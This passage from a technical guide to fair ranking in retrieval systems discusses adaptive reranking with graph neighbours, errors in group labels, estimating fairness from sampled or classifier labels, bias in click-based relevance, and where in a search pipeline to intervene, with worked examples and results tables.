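The number of relevant passages in each group's selection is estimated from past clicks, and the margin of error is subtracted to give a cautious estimate. Suppose the target is two relevant passages. If a group's top ten contain an estimated 2.4, with a margin of error of 0.6, the cautious estimate is 1.8 and the selection is too small. If its top 14 contain an estimated 2.9, with a margin of 0.7, the cautious estimate is 2.2, so 14 is enough. A group with less click data has a wider margin, so it gets more candidates.

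Wang and Joachims tested two versions of this rule on web search data, treating pages without recorded clicks as the disadvantaged group. They replaced a growing share of the relevance model's predictions for that group with noise. Only these two versions found enough relevant pages from the group in all 50 runs at every noise level. They did so by retrieving more pages, which left more pages for the reranker to process.

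This guarantee holds only on average over all queries, so a particular query can still have no relevant passage from a group. The method also needs a group label for every item before retrieval. It is therefore a good choice when the retriever is unreliable but the group labels are reliable.

### Fetching more passages while reranking

Adaptive reranking adds passages to the pool after the first search. Jänich tests a method called GAR, which uses a graph linking each document to its 16 nearest neighbours:

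1. The retriever returns an initial list, and the reranker scores the first batch.
2. GAR finds the neighbours of the documents in that batch and adds any new ones to a waiting list. Each new document temporarily inherits the score of the document that led to it.
3. The reranker scores a batch from the waiting list.
4. GAR alternates between the initial list and the waiting list until the reranker has scored a fixed number of documents.

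Graph-based adaptive reranking (GAR) can find relevant documents that the retriever missed, but ordinary GAR made exposure less fair. With ELECTRA, a neural reranker, attention-weighted rank fairness (AWRF) fell for all seven attributes tested. For most attributes, a document's neighbours usually belonged to the same group as the document, so a search that began with too many documents from one group tended to find more from that group.

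Jänich therefore tries six ways of balancing groups during the process. The one with the best overall results takes high-scoring documents from every group for each batch and gives priority to neighbours found early. With ELECTRA, it produced these results:

| Attribute | AWRF, ordinary reranking | AWRF, GAR | AWRF, balanced GAR | nDCG, ordinary reranking | nDCG, balanced GAR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
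| First letter of title | 0.776 | 0.736 | 0.798 | 0.580 | 0.611 |
| Age of article | 0.679 | 0.655 | 0.742 | 0.580 | 0.594 |
| Popularity | 0.693 | 0.673 | 0.741 | 0.580 | 0.608 |
| Age of topic | 0.548 | 0.540 | 0.605 | 0.580 | 0.574 |
| Number of languages | 0.684 | 0.663 | 0.729 | 0.580 | 0.600 |
| Continent | 0.508 | 0.487 | 0.488 | 0.580 | 0.583 |
| Region, 2021 data | 0.507 | 0.499 | 0.510 | 0.332 | 0.333 |

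These AWRF scores use equal targets and the square root of the Jensen-Shannon divergence, so they aren't comparable with the TREC scores given earlier.

For the first five attributes, balanced GAR raised AWRF by 3–10% over ordinary reranking, and relevance usually rose too. Jänich also reports a 13% gain, but that is over ordinary GAR. For continent, however, balanced GAR was less fair than ordinary reranking. Another of the six methods, which takes equal numbers of neighbours from each group, raised the score for region from 0.507 to 0.539. Operators should therefore test several balancing rules on the attribute they care about.

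A system can also change the query and search again. Jänich tests this with ColBERT, a dense retriever that can expand a query using the top documents from a first search. Adjusting that expansion to favour underexposed groups raised AWRF from 0.481 to 0.516 on the 2022 TREC data and left nDCG at 0.657. The second search adds delay, but it can find documents that the first search missed.

### Wrong, missing and overlapping labels

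A reranker can meet its target exactly and still produce an unbalanced list if the labels are wrong. Suppose a pool has 100 passages, ten of them from group B. A classifier correctly identifies 90% of B's passages but also labels 10% of the others as B:

| Actual group | Labelled B | Labelled other |
| --- | --- | --- |
| B | 9 | 1 |
| Other | 9 | 81 |

Only half of the 18 passages labelled B are from B. If a reranker fills five of the top ten places from those 18, and the labelling errors are unrelated to relevance, about 2.5 of the five will be from B. A fairness check that uses the same labels will still show a perfect balance.

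The reranker could instead use probabilities, counting each passage labelled B as half a B passage. It would then detect the shortage, but to reach an expected five B passages, it would have to fill all ten places with passages labelled B. Better labels would let it correct the shortage with a much smaller change to the ranking.

Someone also has to decide how to group articles with missing labels. In its test on Wikipedia articles, *The Role of Relevance in Fair Ranking* compares Europe with everything else and puts articles without location data in the non-European group. A European article with no location data therefore counts towards the non-European group's exposure. Jänich lists articles of unknown continent as a separate category, alongside Antarctica and five other continents. Equal shares for those seven categories would give a seventh of the exposure each to Antarctica and to articles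 with no known continent, some of which may be on subjects that have no location, such as mathematics.

A passage may also belong to several groups. Suppose a list of five has two passages about Kenya, two about France and one about both. Counting the last passage fully for both gives each country 60%, while splitting it gives each 50%. Assigning it to the first country it mentions could give Kenya 60% and France 40%. The selection rule in Wang and Joachims allows such overlaps and retrieves a passage if it ranks highly enough in any of its groups. This ensures enough candidates but doesn't determine how to count exposure.

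### Estimating fairness from incomplete labels

If people have to label the passages, an operator may be able to afford labels for only a sample. In *Estimation of Fair Ranking Metrics with Incomplete Judgments*, Kırnap, Diaz and colleagues (2021) give higher-ranked items a greater chance of being sampled for labelling, then weight each labelled item by 1 divided by its chance of selection.

For example, suppose each passage in the top half of a ten-item list has a 60% chance of selection and each in the bottom half has a 20% chance. If the sample contains one B passage from each half, the estimated number of B passages is 1/0.6 + 1/0.2, or 6.7. Over many samples, such estimates average out to the true number, but the estimate from one sample of four passages can be far off.

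Sampling error can also make a fair list look unfair. If B has exactly its target share, an error in the estimated share in either direction will appear as a gap. Averaging the shares over many samples or queries before comparing them with the target reduces this problem.

Another option is to correct the classifier's total without trying to correct each label. In the pool of 100 passages, the classifier assigned 18% to B. Its error rates give the corrected share:

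(0.18 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.10

This is an example of quantification, which estimates the size of each group directly. *Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes* (Fabris, Esuli and colleagues, 2021) recommends quantification partly because it can measure group fairness without identifying individuals' sensitive attributes. That protects privacy, but a reranker needs more than a group total to decide which passage to move.

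The correction also needs the classifier's error rates on the top results for a query, which may differ from its error rates on a random sample of documents. *Quantifying Query Fairness Under Unawareness* (2025) stresses that unfairness varies between queries, so one correction for the whole system may not be enough.

Jänich estimates a separate correction for each query, using labelled documents that the same query retrieves. With a collection of 10,000 labelled documents, these were the average errors in an unfairness score based on Kullback-Leibler divergence:

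| Attribute | Counting the classifier's labels | Best correction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Location | 0.212 | 0.132 |
| Gender | 0.068 | 0.037 |
| Age of topic | 0.173 | 0.129 |

The best correction modeled how the classifier's probabilities were distributed within each group and took about eight milliseconds per query. A simpler correction did worse than plain counting for location and age of topic. With only two groups, even the best correction helped very little with location. Better estimates therefore seem most valuable for attributes with several groups, which are also harder to classify.

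### Biased relevance scores

If a reranker allocates exposure by merit, biased relevance scores also bias each group's share of exposure. *The Role of Relevance in Fair Ranking* tested how much errors in the scores change measured group fairness.

The test compared two groups' exposure per unit of relevance as a ratio, where 1 is fair. Relevance scores inferred from clicks gave almost the same ratio as the true scores in all three cases: 3.41 instead of 3.42 on one simulated dataset, 2.21 instead of 2.18 on another, and 0.95 instead of 0.94 for Wikipedia articles. However, the error grew to as much as 0.12 on one dataset when group sizes were unequal.

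This is reassuring about random errors and position bias, but not about prejudice. The simulated readers clicked according to relevance and rank, with no preference for one group. If real readers avoid relevant passages from group B, those passages will look less relevant in the click data.

Correcting for position removes only part of the bias in clicks. Suppose 1,000 people see the first passage and 100 click on it, while 40 see the sixth and six click. Raw clicks favour the first passage, but the sixth has the higher click rate, 15% compared with 10%. *Controlling Fairness and Bias in Dynamic Learning-to-Rank* (2020) builds this kind of correction into a system that learns relevance and balances group exposure as new clicks arrive. But if readers skip a passage because of its author's foreign name, its corrected click rate will still be too low, and a passage that never appears has no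 click rate to correct.

An operator can also rescore underexposed passages from their text. For each document, Jänich uses a language model to generate 20 queries the document could answer, then compares them with the user's query. For the query "Catholicism", an article on the Catholic Church in Germany rose from rank 945 to 33 because a generated question about the country's Catholic bishop matched the query much more closely than the article itself did. Across the six attributes in the 2022 data, the best version raised AWRF by 4–10% with almost no change in nDCG.

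This method raises scores only for the least exposed group, so some of the gain may come simply from giving that group a bonus. Comparing it with a fixed bonus of similar size would show how much the generated queries contribute. If the operator suspects bias in the scores, it would also be sensible to have people judge a sample of passages from each group without seeing the source.

### What readers choose

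Equal exposure doesn't guarantee equal clicks. Suppose groups A and B have the same true relevance, but readers are half as likely to click on a B passage they see as on an A passage. B would then need twice A's exposure to get as many clicks. In the six-passage example, putting all of B first gives it only 1.82 times A's exposure, so no ordering could fully offset the readers' preference.

Joachims and colleagues found in their eye-tracking study that rank influences choices, but neither that study nor LinkedIn's experiment measured whether reranking leads people to choose members of a particular group more often. An operator who wants to improve outcomes for a group should measure clicks, messages or hires for that group, as well as exposure.

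*Shuffling a Few Stalls in a Crowded Bazaar* (2024) warns that research on fairness between document providers may overlook how protected groups of searchers use search engines. Search results can give female and male authors equal exposure and still answer women's questions less well than men's.

### Choosing where to intervene

Reranking is usually the cheapest change to try, but other parts of the system can fix problems that it can't:

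| Change | Can fix | Cannot fix alone | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reranker | An unfair order or mix within the pool | Missing passages | Group information and extra computation for each query |
| Larger pool or adaptive reranking | Relevant passages missed by the first search | Passages absent from the corpus | More passages to score and, for GAR, a graph of the corpus |
| Retriever | Consistently low scores for some groups | Gaps in the corpus | Training data, retraining and often new passage vectors |
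| Corpus | Missing sources or viewpoints | A retriever or generator that neglects them | Finding, licensing, checking and indexing documents |
| Generator | Biased use of the passages | Evidence that never reaches the prompt | Retraining or access to the model, followed by new tests |

An operator can find where to intervene by collecting questions with a known good group B passage and tracing each passage through the system. If the corpus doesn't contain the passage, the operator has to add it. If the retriever ranks it 60th and the pool holds only 20, a larger pool or adaptive reranking may be enough. If it is in the pool but misses the top five, the reranker is the place to start. If it reaches the prompt but the answer doesn't use it, the operator should test the generator, whose own bias may require a different correction for each topic.
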